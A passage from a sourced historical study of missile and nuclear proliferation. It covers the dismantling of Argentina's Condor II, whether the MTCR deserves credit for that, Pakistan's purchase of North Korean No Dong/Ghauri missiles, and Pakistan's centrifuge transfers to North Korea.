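A month earlier, Argentina had come close to launching the missile. The air force commander, Ernesto Crespo, prepared a public test at Cabo Raso on the Patagonian coast and invited President Alfonsín and the American ambassador. NTI attributes the test's cancellation to pressure from the United States and Argentina's own foreign ministry. American officials told the Los Angeles Times they thought guidance problems had forced a postponement. Both explanations may be right. A rehearsal of the launch preparations and software that year had revealed serious technical problems, and by late 1988 difficulties in linking the guidance and control systems had halted the project.

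Condor II probably never flew. The Federation of American Scientists' *Missile Programs* mentions an Argentine press account of a test over 504 km in March 1989 but calls it doubtful that any flight took place. NTI, apparently describing the same story, says only that the air force had scheduled a test over that distance.

Egypt was under pressure from the United States by late 1987, and it was also unhappy with Consen. In 1988 it threatened to cut its funding because the company had fallen behind. Then came the Helmy case, which led directly to Defence Minister Abdel Halim Abu Ghazala, who had recruited Helmy. President Hosni Mubarak removed him on 15 April 1989, five days after the BBC film. (NTI's overview puts this in 1988, but its chronology and the Wisconsin Project agree on April 1989.)

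In September 1989, Assistant Secretary of State John Kelly testified to Congress that Egypt had left the project. The Federation of American Scientists notes that he did not explain when or why. Helmy's arrest had embarrassed the Egyptian government, but the United States had not cut its roughly $2 billion in annual aid to Egypt in response. American officials had similarly spared Israel's aid when they found Israel helping South Africa.

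Egypt also did not withdraw completely. The Wisconsin Project reports that Egyptian experts worked at a missile complex south of Baghdad until Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and that an explosion there in August 1989 killed hundreds of people, including Egyptian engineers. A State Department official later described the missile in Egypt as "on life support", with some research continuing.

### Menem against the air force

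Carlos Menem became president of Argentina on 8 July 1989, when prices were rising by about 150 per cent a month and the country was $4 billion behind on its foreign debt payments. During the campaign he had defended the Condor as a peaceful project, but shortly before taking office he said that Argentina lacked the political capacity and international standing to sustain it.

Menem was no more consistent once in office. In Washington on 27 September 1989, President Bush urged him to suspend the missile project, and a Pentagon official told the new air force chief, José Juliá, that Argentina would otherwise get no American credits or assistance. Menem then told reporters he would continue. According to an American military intelligence report, he ordered the air force to drop the project in October, but in November and December there were many signs that work continued. The report left open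 whether the project was "dead or not".

Menem may have had another reason to end Condor II. Domingo Cavallo, his first foreign minister, claimed in a 1997 book that the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi had supported Menem's campaign in return for a promise to negotiate the sale of the missile. Cavallo wrote that Menem learned of this when he met Gaddafi in September 1989, and that it made him more determined to stop the programme. This account is convenient for Menem because it makes his advisers responsible for the promise, but a former party treasurer made a similar allegation about Libyan money.

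On 21 April 1990 the defence minister announced that the project was frozen because of "a political decision and lack of funds". American officials wanted more than an announcement. When Juliá told a State Department official in May that the Condor had died, the official replied that it "has died many times, but still it continues dying".

Menem signed a secret decree on 20 July that dissolved INTESA, the state-supported company Alfonsín had approved in 1987, and cancelled its contracts to develop and export missile technology. In late August he also cancelled Consen's contract, according to a CIA report that the Federation of American Scientists summarises. Iraq had invaded Kuwait between the two decisions, and Argentina was about to send two warships to join the American-led coalition.

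Cavallo now began to expose the project himself. In September 1990 he showed an opposition deputy one of Alfonsín's secret decrees as proof that Iraq had taken part. In a letter of January 1991 he argued that Argentina had never developed the Condor independently, but had received foreign technology in exchange for letting foreigners use its territory to do business with Iraq. A staff member of an American congressional committee, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq*, more bluntly called Argentina "a kind of hideaway spot".

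Cavallo's account leaves out the air force, which had wanted its own missile since the Falklands War. But he was right that the European companies needed a place to work. MBB had offered in 1985 to relocate the project for that reason.

About a dozen American officials toured the sites in January 1991, with reluctant air force escorts, and left unconvinced that the work had stopped. Cavallo, who had just become economy minister, concluded that Argentina could not have good relations with the United States or get World Bank help with its debts while it kept the missile. From mid-April he fought for 43 days with Defence Minister Antonio Erman González, who opposed destroying the plant. Crespo, by then retired, said that Argentina would become a "banana republic" if it gave up the Condor. Menem had him punished, and Crespo's successor, Juliá, sentenced him to 30 days of house arrest.

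Decree 995 ended the dispute on 28 May 1991. It ordered the "complete and irreversible cancellation" of the Condor II and transferred its staff, plant and materials to a new civilian body, the National Space Activities Commission, which answered directly to the president. The government also announced that it would follow the MTCR's rules.

The decree proved hard to carry out. That August, the head of the new commission said "no one has talked about destroying anything". The air force obstructed an inventory of the missile parts, and the defence ministry did not formally hand over Falda del Carmen until February 1992, at a secret ceremony. In August 1992 the first stages of 14 missiles were still in storage at the site. The government was afraid to blow them up there because a million people in nearby Córdoba, an opposition stronghold, would hear the explosions. Several French guidance systems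 were missing, and American officials wondered whether the air force had hidden them or sent them to Iraq.

The solution was to send the parts abroad for destruction. In January 1993 a ship took 41 containers to the Spanish port of Rota, from where they were to go on to the United States. The cargo included 14 engines and either 17 or 30 airframes, depending on the source. The Americans complained that important components were missing. Hard-line air force officers had kept them back, and it was mid-September before the government obtained two guidance systems, three computers and some launching equipment and shipped these to Spain as well.

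Defence Minister Oscar Camilión said the dismantling was "all finished", although the United States was still asking for a fuel mixer, an X-ray machine, drawings and software. The plant survived, and in 1997 the space commission opened a satellite ground station on the site.

In return, the United States agreed in February 1993 to let Argentina buy advanced computers, nuclear technology and aircraft guidance systems, and in November Argentina joined the MTCR.

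### What the inspectors found in Iraq

According to American reports, Iraq withdrew from the Condor II in 1988 or 1989, when the war with Iran had exhausted its resources. It continued building its own plants, so the withdrawal can only have meant that it stopped funding its partners. In June 1990 the CIA expected Iraq to be the first of the three countries to produce the missile, possibly by the early 1990s.

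UN weapons inspectors gained access to Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. By the spring of 1993 there were reports of Condor components in Iraq, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. In August 1993, according to NTI's chronology, the inspectors found three plants identical to those at Falda del Carmen and two rocket motors whose serial numbers matched motors made there. The inspectors concluded that Iraq's Badr-2000 was a "technical derivation" of the Condor II.

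These findings undermined years of official denials. As recently as March 1991, González had denied that Argentina built the missile in partnership with Egypt and Iraq. Argentina's defence ministry now confirmed that the motors were Argentine and that Condor "elements" had reached Iraq through Egypt before the war. Camilión accepted that the Argentine and Iraqi plants seemed identical, but insisted that Argentina had transferred none of its own technology to Iraq, because the technology was "fundamentally German". He told the Los Angeles Times that he did not know whether the engines sent to Egypt had stayed there, and would not rule out that Iraqi technicians had worked in Argentina.

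The matching serial numbers are strong evidence that Egypt passed the motors on, but they do not show who in Argentina knew. The Egyptian government could have explained much more, but it refused the UN inspectors' requests for information about the Condor II.

### Was it the MTCR's success?

American officials have often presented the end of the Condor II as the best example of what the MTCR can do. *Official Notes Success of 1987 Missile Control Regime* (Gomez 1992) quotes an unnamed official who called the program's end "directly attributable" to the regime. Robert Walpole, who had followed the Condor at the State Department, told the Senate in 1999 that the MTCR and American non-proliferation efforts had "put a stop to the program". In 2000, the former CIA analyst Michael Hardin called it the most successful case of missile non-proliferation.

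The MTCR was initially weak as a set of export rules. Three months after it began, Iraq could still contract with a Consen company for its own plants. Consen was registered in Switzerland, and the network also had companies or suppliers in Austria and Sweden. None of these countries was among the regime's seven founders. Even Italy, a founder, could not convict anyone for the SNIA exports. In April 1990, the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that the regime had made covert cooperation more important to the partners.

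The regime was more useful as a basis for joint pressure. By 1992 it had 22 members, including Switzerland, Austria and Sweden. It gave American officials an agreed standard to hold their allies to, and later let them offer Argentina membership as a reward. But the Helmy prosecution relied on older American export laws, and the United States alone threatened to withhold credits from Argentina. Walpole also credited American efforts outside the regime, so his claim is more defensible than the unnamed official's.

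The main rival explanation is a lack of money. Blinder (2024), who interviewed Argentine air force officers, argues in *The Press and the Intelligence Community* that foreign pressure and the economic crisis ended the programme together, and that hyperinflation set the decisive limit on the budget. The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry estimated that Argentina would have needed at least $6.6 billion to continue without its partners, about twice the cost of the whole original programme and more than the country could have raised in 1989.

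A lack of money explains why work stopped much better than it explains why the government then spent three years taking the finished motors away from its own officers. Argentina could have stored them cheaply and waited for better times, which seems to be what the air force wanted. Busso offers a better explanation in *La relación Argentina-Estados Unidos en la post-guerra fría*, arguing that the United States explicitly linked the missile's destruction to economic support, military cooperation and access to technology, just as Menem was making good relations with Washington the centre of his foreign policy. A president with other plans might have accepted the freeze but refused to destroy the missile. Alfonsín, for one, later called the termination a "useless, anti-Argentine, and unnecessary gesture".

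The effects of technical problems are harder to separate from those of the export controls. The CIA wrote in 1990 that international pressure, the MTCR and technical difficulties, particularly with guidance and control, had together almost halted the work in Argentina and Egypt by July 1989. Argentina had relied on European companies for guidance, so losing suppliers would have made those problems worse. But Juliá told American officials in 1989 that guidance work had stopped for several months for lack of money. One retired brigadier told Blinder that the missile's power to deter had been partly a "myth", because its guidance was too inaccurate at 1,000 km for anything but a nuclear warhead, which Argentina was unlikely to get.

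Argentina announced the freeze more than three months before Iraq invaded Kuwait, so the Gulf War cannot explain it. The war probably helped Cavallo against the air force, because a missile developed with Iraq was much harder to justify once Argentine ships were serving in the coalition against Iraq.

The war ended Condor II in Iraq. The CIA had judged in June 1990 that Iraq's missile projects would be "difficult, if not impossible, to stop". Cutting off foreign help might have delayed Iraq's Condor II until the middle or late 1990s, but the agency did not expect it to end the project. At most, then, the MTCR ended the project in Argentina and helped end it in Egypt.

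Egypt also kept pursuing missiles. It concentrated on simpler Scuds, which it was learning to build with help from North Korea. In 2000, *Jane's Defence Weekly* reported that Israeli and American intelligence sources believed Egypt had passed missile technology from the Condor programme to the North Koreans.

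## Pakistan's missile purchases from North Korea, 1992–1998

Egypt was one of several customers for North Korea's missiles. North Korea learned to copy the Soviet Scud in the 1980s and sold the copies to Iran, Syria and others for hard currency. By 1992 it was developing a larger missile, which Western analysts call the No Dong, with a range of at least 1,000 km. Pakistan was interested in this missile. The two countries had traded conventional arms for years, and their missile engineers had worked together in the mid-1980s, when both governments were helping Iran in its war with Iraq.

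### Why Pakistan needed a new supplier

By the early 1990s Pakistan could build a nuclear weapon but had no dependable way to deliver one. According to *Pakistan and North Korea* (2002), a briefing by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), Pakistan had at first relied on 40 F-16 fighters acquired from the United States in the mid-1980s. Relying on them became a poor long-term plan when American aid ended in October 1990 (the briefing dates the cutoff a year too early). Pakistan's own missiles could not replace the jets, since the Hatf 1, first tested in 1989, could carry 500 kg only 80 km. The country also had few missile engineers and no satellite-launch programme to build on.

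Pakistan turned to China first. In 1989 it agreed to buy 34 M-11 missiles, which can carry 500 kg over 300 km, the MTCR's threshold for Category I. From Pakistani territory they could reach only a limited number of targets in western India. China was reluctant to sell anything with a longer range, largely because the United States was pressing it to follow the MTCR's rules. IISS suggests that Pakistan turned to North Korea for this reason. No Pakistani document confirms the motive, but the timing is consistent with it. If IISS is right, pressure on China led Pakistan to a supplier that the MTCR could not influence.

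A. Q. Khan ran Khan Research Laboratories (KRL), which enriched uranium at Kahuta. His rivals at the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission had taken the lead in designing the nuclear weapons and also managed the M-11 purchase. IISS thinks Khan may have promoted the No Dong to restore his laboratory's standing. This is a guess about his motives, but the split between the two organisations is well attested. An Arms Control Association review of *Eating Grass*, a history of the Pakistani bomb, describes Khan's laboratory working on uranium and liquid-fuelled missiles while the commission worked on plutonium and solid-fuelled ones.

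North Korea apparently did business with both sides. In 1996 Taiwanese officials seized 15 tons of a solid-fuel ingredient that a freighter was carrying from North Korea for Pakistan's space agency, which worked with the commission.

### From the first visits to the contract

In July 1992 the *Washington Times* reported that Pakistani officials had examined a No Dong prototype in North Korea, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments*. North Korea's foreign minister visited Pakistan the following month. Joseph Bermudez writes in his 1999 history of North Korea's missiles that Pakistani and Iranian specialists watched the No Dong's first successful flight in May 1993, though his account relies heavily on interviews with unnamed people. IISS also says Pakistani engineers were at that test.

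Benazir Bhutto returned to office as Pakistan's prime minister that October and flew to Pyongyang at the end of December. She denied at the time that missiles were on the agenda, but more than ten years later, in exile, she told the Japanese newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* that they had been. Dawn's *Missile technology bought from N Korea* quotes her, in translation, as saying that through the visit "we managed to obtain long-range missile technology". Outlook India's *How the 90s Shaped a Khan Kim Axis* quotes another 2004 interview, in which she said that Khan had told her the technology was available and that she had raised it with Kim Il-sung, North Korea's leader. She said that he agreed and that "it was done for cash".

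The journalist Shyam Bhatia gave a very different account in a book published in 2008, a few months after Bhutto's assassination. He wrote that in 2003 she had told him a secret he must not reveal during her lifetime. According to the Washington Post report reproduced in History News Network's *Bhutto Dealt Nuclear Secrets to N. Korea, Book Says*, she told him she had smuggled uranium-enrichment data into North Korea to help secure the missile deal. The Cato Institute's *Atomic Market* adds Bhatia's detail that she carried the data on CDs in her overcoat. Swarajya's *Did Pakistan Make North Korea a Nuclear Power* gives another version, in which she believed the deal was for cash, knew nothing of a nuclear exchange, and came home with a bag of technical papers and disks.

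These accounts agree that Pakistan got missile technology from the visit, and Bhutto's admission is good evidence for this because it contradicts what she said at the time. Only Bhatia says she carried nuclear secrets to Pyongyang. He was the only witness to the conversation, and he published when she could no longer reply. David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security said the story "makes sense", given some odd North Korean purchases in the late 1980s. Those purchases are evidence that North Korea was interested in enrichment early, but not that Bhutto delivered the CDs. A Pakistani official involved in investigating Khan reportedly dated North Korea's orders for centrifuge parts to 1997–2000, several years after the trip.

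According to the Taipei Times (2004), Bhutto recalled that unnamed people had proposed to her government that it sell nuclear technology to earn foreign currency, and that she had talked them out of it.

North Korean delegations visited Pakistan twice in 1994. In November 1995 Marshal Choe Kwang, the defence minister, met Pakistan's president, defence minister and senior commanders. Bermudez believes that Choe finalised an agreement there for major components, 12 to 25 complete No Dong missiles and at least one mobile launcher. The seniority of the officials Choe met makes it very unlikely that Khan bought the missiles privately, and Pakistan no longer claims that he did. In his 2006 memoir President Musharraf acknowledged a "government-to-government deal" for ballistic missiles and the technology to make them (quoted in Abbas, *Pak-N Korea Nuke Deals Involved AQ Khan & Pakistan Army*).

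### The flights and the Ghauri test

In the spring of 1996, North Korea delivered most of what it had promised KRL, according to Bermudez. But the air traffic that foreign intelligence services noticed began only in late 1997. IISS reports nearly three cargo flights a month between the two countries that autumn and about three times as many in January 1998. The Congressional Research Service gives a similar figure, about nine a month.

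If the missiles had already arrived, the aircraft must have been carrying something else. The cargo may have been for a launch that was only months away. IISS mentions North Korean crews who specialised in telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight. The cargo may also have been factory equipment. The Rumsfeld Commission, which assessed missile threats for the US Congress in 1998, believed that North Korea had supplied production facilities as well as missiles, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Pakistan's Nuclear Capable Missiles*. Or Bermudez may have dated the deliveries too early. Outlook India's timeline has parts for 12 missiles arriving in 1997, on 11 flights by Pakistani C-130 military transports.

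On 6 April 1998 Pakistan launched the missile under the name Ghauri and presented it as a domestic design. It gave the maximum range as 1,500 km and said the test had covered 1,100 km. Wright (1998), in *An Analysis of the Pakistani Ghauri Missile Test of April 6, 1998*, calculated that the reported flight time and altitude were consistent with a flight of either 1,100 km or 700 km. The shorter distance would match the impact site near Quetta that most newspapers gave. Some Indian commentators doubted that there had been a launch, since Indian radars had not detected one. Wright replied that radars set up to find aircraft could easily miss a missile, and that American intelligence apparently believed the test was real.

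David Wright, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, also thought the Ghauri was somewhat smaller than the No Dong. Pakistani reports gave its weight as about 16 tonnes, and he estimated the No Dong at 18.5. He concluded that the difference supported the view, which he attributed to the US government, that Pakistan had not received a complete missile. But a year later Bermudez put the No Dong at about 16 tonnes, which removes the difference. He took some of his other figures for the missile from Iranian and Pakistani statements, so the match may be partly circular. Bermudez stated flatly that the Ghauri was a No Dong made in North Korea.

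Within weeks, the United States imposed sanctions on KRL and the North Korean trading company Changgwang Sinyong. The trade continued despite the sanctions and the publicity. In 1999, at the port of Kandla, Indian customs officers searched a North Korean ship whose manifest listed water-purification equipment. They found missile components bound for Pakistan and 22 technical manuals for Scud-type missiles.

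### How many missiles?

The published counts differ partly because they measure different things. Several come from June 1998 newspaper reports collected in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Pakistan Missile Chronology* (2011), which warns that its sources conflict and often could not be verified.

| Count | What it refers to | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| No complete missiles | Transfers up to April 1998 | Early American view, reported by Wright |
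| 5 to 12 | Assembly kits sent in 1994–1997 | A Jane's reference work cited by the Congressional Research Service; North Korea denied it |
| 10 or 11 | Missiles sent through China | Unnamed Western experts in the press, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative chronology; China denied any missile transfers |
| 12 | Ghauris that Pakistan had by June 1998 | Unnamed American intelligence officials in the press, in the same chronology |
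| 12 to 25 | Complete missiles | Bermudez, from unnamed interviews; IISS and the Congressional Research Service give the same range |

The two later publications that give 12 to 25 may well be repeating Bermudez, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. A total of about a dozen by mid-1998 is compatible with most of the figures in the table, particularly if some observers counted a kit as a missile. It also fits the Congressional Research Service's estimate that Pakistan had 5 to 10 Ghauris in service in 2006.

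The number of missiles North Korea shipped matters less if it also supplied a factory, because Pakistan could then build more itself after the deliveries stopped. Pakistan was still test-firing the Ghauri in December 2010.

### Cash or barter

Pakistan was short of money when payment for the missiles was probably due. Its foreign reserves in 1996 were $773 million, enough for about three weeks of imports, and it avoided default only with help from the International Monetary Fund and $500 million borrowed from domestic banks. North Korea wanted a way to make bomb material that its 1994 agreement with the United States did not directly address. Daniel Pinkston, an analyst cited by the Congressional Research Service, suggested that the currency crisis might have made a swap of missiles for centrifuge technology attractive. Visits between the two countries increased in 1997, though missile work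 alone could explain that.

Price estimates weaken the argument from poverty, although no price for the No Dong deal is public. Bermudez estimates that North Korea's smaller Scud-type missiles cost $1.5 million to $2 million each, and he cites South Korean press reports from 1999 of a $6 million price for the larger Taepo Dong. At those prices, Pakistan's missiles would have cost between $18 million (12 at the lowest price) and $150 million (25 at the highest), or between 2 and 20 per cent of its 1996 reserves. That was a lot to spend during a crisis, but Pakistan had already paid several times as much for the F-16s it never received.

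A factory would have cost considerably more. In 1992, American officials reportedly valued a North Korean sale to Syria that included Scuds and production equipment at $250 million.

Pakistani officials have always said that Pakistan paid for the missiles in cash. In November 2002 a presidential spokesman said there was "no truth" "whatsoever" in reports that it had traded nuclear technology for them, according to Dawn's *Pakistan denies arms deal with North Korea* (2002). Musharraf and Bhutto, who were political opponents, both later said that Pakistan had paid with money. So did General Khalid Kidwai, who oversaw the country's nuclear arsenal. According to a summary by the Indian think tank C3S, he described the deal as a legitimate commercial contract between the two states for medium-range missiles. Their agreement is some evidence of a cash purchase, but each had a strong reason to deny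 a barter, which would have implicated the government and the army in nuclear sales and could have triggered American sanctions.

The most specific evidence for barter is a letter to Khan dated 15 July 1998, apparently from Jon Byong Ho, who managed North Korea's missile and nuclear trade. It asks Khan to give "the agreed documents, components, etc." to a North Korean official, "to be flown back when our plane returns after delivery of missile components". Khan passed the letter to the journalist Simon Henderson, and the *Washington Post* published it in 2011. Khan is a suspect source because he wanted to show that generals had approved his dealings. But an unnamed specialist in Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011) thought the letter was genuine, partly because some details undercut Khan's own story. For example, the letter describes him as the main organiser of the trade and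 says Pakistan's military intelligence service interfered with it.

The same specialist concluded that Pakistan may have paid cash for the missiles of the mid-1990s but probably not for the factory. *For the Love of Money* (Henderson 2011) instead describes access to Pakistan's centrifuges as part of the missile deal itself. The letter can't settle this because it dates from more than two years after the deliveries that Bermudez places in 1996. Henderson also reports that North Koreans bribed Pakistani military officials with over $3 million. The bribes may help explain why officers cooperated, but they don't explain how Pakistan paid for its missiles, since the money went from the seller's side to the buyer's.

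Abbas considers the alternative that the government bought the missiles for cash in 1993 and Khan sold centrifuge technology separately between 1997 and 1999. He objects that Khan could not have hosted North Korean nuclear scientists at KRL in 1999 without the army's permission. This is a good argument that Khan did not act alone, but it doesn't show that the army was using the technology to pay for missiles.

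Bank records would be the most useful evidence of whether Pakistan bought the missiles or bartered for them. If Pakistan's government paid Changgwang Sinyong or another North Korean agency roughly the contract price in the mid-1990s, it bought the first missiles. The contract might show whether Pakistan also agreed to provide nuclear technology in return, and whether the factory was included or came under a later agreement. Missile deliveries that continued after the payments stopped, while centrifuge parts were going to North Korea, would suggest barter. Records of what the aircraft carried back to North Korea would help more than records of what they brought to Pakistan, because they would have delivered the same missile parts in either case.

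In 2006 the Congressional Research Service noted that some people thought Pakistan should be able to prove it had paid cash, but no such proof has become public. For now, the evidence best fits a cash purchase of the first missiles followed by a swap for production technology, though the case for the swap depends heavily on a single letter.

### Did North Korea test its missile in Pakistan?

By Bermudez's count, North Korea flew the No Dong successfully only once in the 1990s, in May 1993, when it travelled 500 km, well short of its full range. North Korea called off a test in April 1994, apparently because of its nuclear talks with the United States, and another in October 1996. The next three flights took place in its customers' countries. Pakistan launched a No Dong in April 1998, Iran launched its own version that July, and Pakistan launched another in April 1999 under the name Ghauri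 2.

Pakistan's first launch would therefore have been very useful to North Korea, since even 700 km was farther than the missile had flown before. IISS says that North Korean missile crews were present and apparently helped with the launch. Bermudez also believes that North Koreans attended both this launch and the Iranian test. Neither source identifies a witness, but it is unsurprising that North Korea would help a new customer fire an unfamiliar missile.

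It is less certain that the crews took the test results home. The Wisconsin Project says that North Korea "is able to receive performance data" from its customers' tests, but doesn't explain how it knows. IISS attributes the idea to "some analysts", who thought North Korea might have wanted the data as part of its payment. If the reports of telemetry crews on the cargo flights are right, North Korea had specialists in Pakistan who could have collected the data, and it had good reason to collect it.

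IISS adds that the data would have been especially valuable because North Korea had stopped testing at home after its Taepo Dong flew over Japan in August 1998. But the moratorium ran from September 1999 to July 2006, and all three customer flights that Bermudez lists came before it, so the dates don't support this as a motive for the known launches.

Any claim that North Korea used its customers to get around the moratorium has to rest on later tests. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* lists an Iranian flight in 2000, and an Outlook India commentary that is openly hostile to Pakistan describes a Ghauri launch on 25 May 2002. Neither source reports that North Koreans were present. Bermudez had also noted by 1999 that Iran was apparently replacing parts of the missile with Russian technology, so North Korea would have learned less about its own design from each Iranian flight.

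If North Korea did receive data, the arrangement would still have suited it. North Korea broke no promise when Pakistan launched a missile, because Pakistan owned the missile and fired it from its own soil. North Korea also needed only to send a crew with the goods it had sold, whereas Israel had needed cover stories for hundreds of people at Overberg.

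## Centrifuges for North Korea and the slow exposure of the exchange, 1997–2011

North Korea could already make plutonium when it sold its missiles to Pakistan. Its Yongbyon nuclear complex had a small reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium from the spent fuel. In the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea promised to stop running them. International inspectors watched the idle facilities and the stored fuel, and work stopped on two larger reactors. In return, the United States and its partners were to build two modern power reactors, a type much less suited to making bomb material.

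### What the 1994 agreement left out

The negotiators knew that North Korea could also make a bomb from enriched uranium. The Congressional Research Service quotes Robert Gallucci, who led the American side, as saying he told senators in 1995 that North Korea could cheat and would probably do so with centrifuges. "The program we knew about we could monitor," he said. His team left the search for secret sites to the intelligence services because it did not think North Korea would agree to inspections beyond the known ones.

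The agreement did deal with enrichment indirectly, by requiring North Korea to make progress on its 1992 declaration with South Korea, which banned enrichment plants. That process languished. The 2003 edition of the Congressional Research Service study explains that safeguards required North Korea to declare an enrichment plant only when it brought safeguarded material into the plant. North Korea could have built and equipped one before that without telling the inspectors.

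A secret centrifuge plant is also hard to find from outside. Reactors and plutonium plants often have distinctive shapes, connections to water and power, and emissions. Centrifuge plants can be small, and they use little electricity and emit very little. Satellite pictures are most useful when analysts already know which site to watch, and in North Korea they did not. In the late 1990s an American team visited a suspicious site at Kumchang-ni and concluded that it was not nuclear.

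North Korea had tried to develop uranium enrichment without Pakistan. It bought equipment from European companies in the late 1980s. Olli Heinonen, who led the IAEA's investigation of A. Q. Khan, writes in *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (2020) that the country's first attempts ran into difficulties. Working centrifuges from Pakistan could save North Korea years of experiments and some of the foreign purchases that might have exposed its program. Aircraft were already flying between the two countries for the missile trade, so a few extra crates would not have stood out.

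### What Pakistan supplied

The published numbers of centrifuges range from four to thousands. In November 2002 a Japanese report said Pakistan had exported 2,000 to 3,000 centrifuge rotors, the parts that spin. Another report at the time mentioned only a complete design package for the rotor assembly.

President Musharraf's own count of the centrifuges rose over time. In August 2005 he told the Japanese news agency Kyodo that Khan had passed on centrifuges, "parts and complete", but that he did not remember how many, according to Rediff's *Musharraf says A Q Khan transferred centrifuges to N Korea* (2005). The next month he said "probably a dozen", according to an agency report that Space War published as *Musharraf*. A year later, in his memoir *In the Line of Fire*, Musharraf (2006) wrote of "nearly two dozen" machines, including both the older P-1 and the more advanced P-2. He wrote that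 Khan had also supplied some accessories and coaching, including visits to top-secret plants.

Other sources are fairly close to that last figure. Arms Control Wonk's *Musharraf On Khan & North Korea* traces a count of 20 to the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*. Heinonen accepts two dozen and also lists a small amount of uranium hexafluoride, the uranium compound that centrifuges process. Khan has said he helped provide four P-2s, but he has separately described a shipment of used P-1s, so the total was more than four.

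North Korea could not have made a bomb with two dozen centrifuges. The Congressional Research Service says it would have needed thousands to produce enough uranium for one or two weapons. Heinonen calls the delivery "a starter kit" for learning to build more, and estimates that North Korea could have had a small demonstration plant by 2005 at the earliest. He cites David Albright's finding that North Korea was buying enough material for 8,000 to 12,000 centrifuges around 2002 and 2003. The Japanese figure is probably wrong, because North Korea would have had less need for this material if it had already received thousands of finished rotors.

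Musharraf told Kyodo that the transfers had not helped North Korea acquire nuclear weapons. That may be true of its first bombs, which used plutonium, but it understates how useful working samples and training are to a country struggling to copy a difficult machine.

The delivery date is uncertain too. A Pakistani official dated the orders for P-1 parts to 1997–2000, and Khan and Albright both dated a shipment to 2000. The book *Eating Grass* dates the assistance to as late as 2002. These dates may refer to separate consignments.

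### Nuclear specialists among the missile engineers

Pakistan's missile purchase gave North Koreans a legitimate reason to be at KRL, where Pakistan also enriched its uranium. Musharraf, who was then army chief, writes that soon after early 1999 he received a report that North Korean nuclear experts had arrived "under the guise of missile engineers" and were getting secret briefings on centrifuges. He and two senior officers, one of them the intelligence chief, questioned Khan, who denied it. Musharraf says he remained apprehensive, but he left Khan in charge of the laboratory for another two years.

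The aircraft provided similar cover. Musharraf describes a tip that a chartered plane going to North Korea to collect missiles would also carry "irregular" cargo for Khan. Soldiers or officials searched the plane before departure and found nothing. Musharraf later heard that someone had warned Khan's people.

Kang Tae-yun, North Korea's representative in Islamabad, was officially an economic counsellor, but Henderson describes him as the coordinator of nuclear and missile cooperation, working closely with Khan. According to Khan, Kang tried to buy special steel for centrifuges from Russia in 1997, and the British authorities impounded a sample shipped to him on a British Airways flight.

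Accounts differ on how often Khan went to North Korea. The Congressional Research Service puts the number at 13, while Abbas reports that Khan claimed only two visits, one of them at Musharraf's request.

Pakistani export law would not have stopped him. In the summer of 2000 the government advertised procedures for exporting nuclear goods, including gas centrifuges. The commerce ministry withdrew the notice several days later, saying it was still considering the rules. The regulations Pakistan did adopt explicitly exempted agencies of the defence ministry, so a weapons laboratory under military control might not have needed the permission that an ordinary company needed to export such equipment.

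### American sanctions and warnings, 1998–2001

The first American penalty took effect on 17 April 1998, eleven days after the Ghauri test, but it was for missiles rather than centrifuges. *U.S. Imposes Sanctions on Pakistan, N. Korea Following Missile Test* (Diamond, 1998) reports that American officials visiting Islamabad told the Pakistani government about the penalty in person.

The U.S. State Department's *Imposition of Missile Proliferation Sanctions Against Entities in North Korea and Pakistan* (1998) applied two-year penalties under the 1990 missile law to Pakistan's Khan Research Laboratories (KRL) and North Korea's Changgwang Sinyong Corporation. The penalties included a ban on sales to the United States. Because North Korea had a state-run economy, similar penalties covered its government's work on missiles, electronics, space systems and military aircraft.

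These measures were unlikely to hurt either organisation much. Changgwang Sinyong was already under American missile sanctions when the new ones began, and KRL was a weapons laboratory with little reason to sell to Americans. The notice did not mention centrifuges, although North Korea had been ordering centrifuge parts since 1997, if the Pakistani official's dates are right. The sanctions expired in April 2000, the year Khan says a shipment left.

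A former American official said there were clear signs by 1999 that North Korea was actively interested in enrichment. American officials reportedly raised their suspicions with Pakistan in 2000, and President Clinton reportedly brought up Khan's links to North Korea when he visited Islamabad that year. Pakistani investigators then found large deposits in the personal bank accounts of KRL scientists. The Pakistani government told the Americans that individuals were responsible.

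Khan left KRL at the end of March 2001. The Congressional Research Service says this was reportedly at American insistence, while Musharraf presents it as his own decision. Musharraf let Khan's contract expire and retired the head of the Atomic Energy Commission at the same time, so that Khan would not seem singled out. Khan became a presidential adviser with the rank of federal minister. Musharraf later admitted the removal had not worked, because Khan apparently became more active through his network's branch in Dubai.

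The American public could have learned of the nuclear suspicions that June, when Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage told the *Financial Times* that retired employees of Pakistan's nuclear agency might be spreading technology to North Korea and others. Weeks later, a senior official said that Armitage's remark had caused confusion and that the cooperation was limited to missiles.

The intelligence services were partly responsible for the caution. In the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*, current and former officials said that the agencies knew at least the outlines of Khan's business but regularly objected to shutting it down. Some said the agencies were reluctant to lose a source of information, since the National Security Agency was listening to his communications. Others said the evidence in 2000 and 2001 was too limited to act on. According to a *Washington Post*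 investigation summarised by Dawn, in the second half of 2001 the CIA and British intelligence believed Khan had more than one customer but could identify only Libya. This is hard to reconcile with the warning about North Korea in 2000, unless the agencies considered the North Korean dealings separate or still unproven.

### The confrontation of October 2002

In early October 2002, Assistant Secretary of State James Kelly confronted North Korean officials about a secret enrichment programme. American officials said the North Koreans admitted to it, but North Korea later denied both the programme and the admission. The White House announced the dispute on 16 October, and within two days the *New York Times* had named Pakistan as a supplier.

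In a paper distributed to Congress that November, the CIA said North Korea had begun its centrifuge programme in 2000 and was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. The agency did not know where the plant was.

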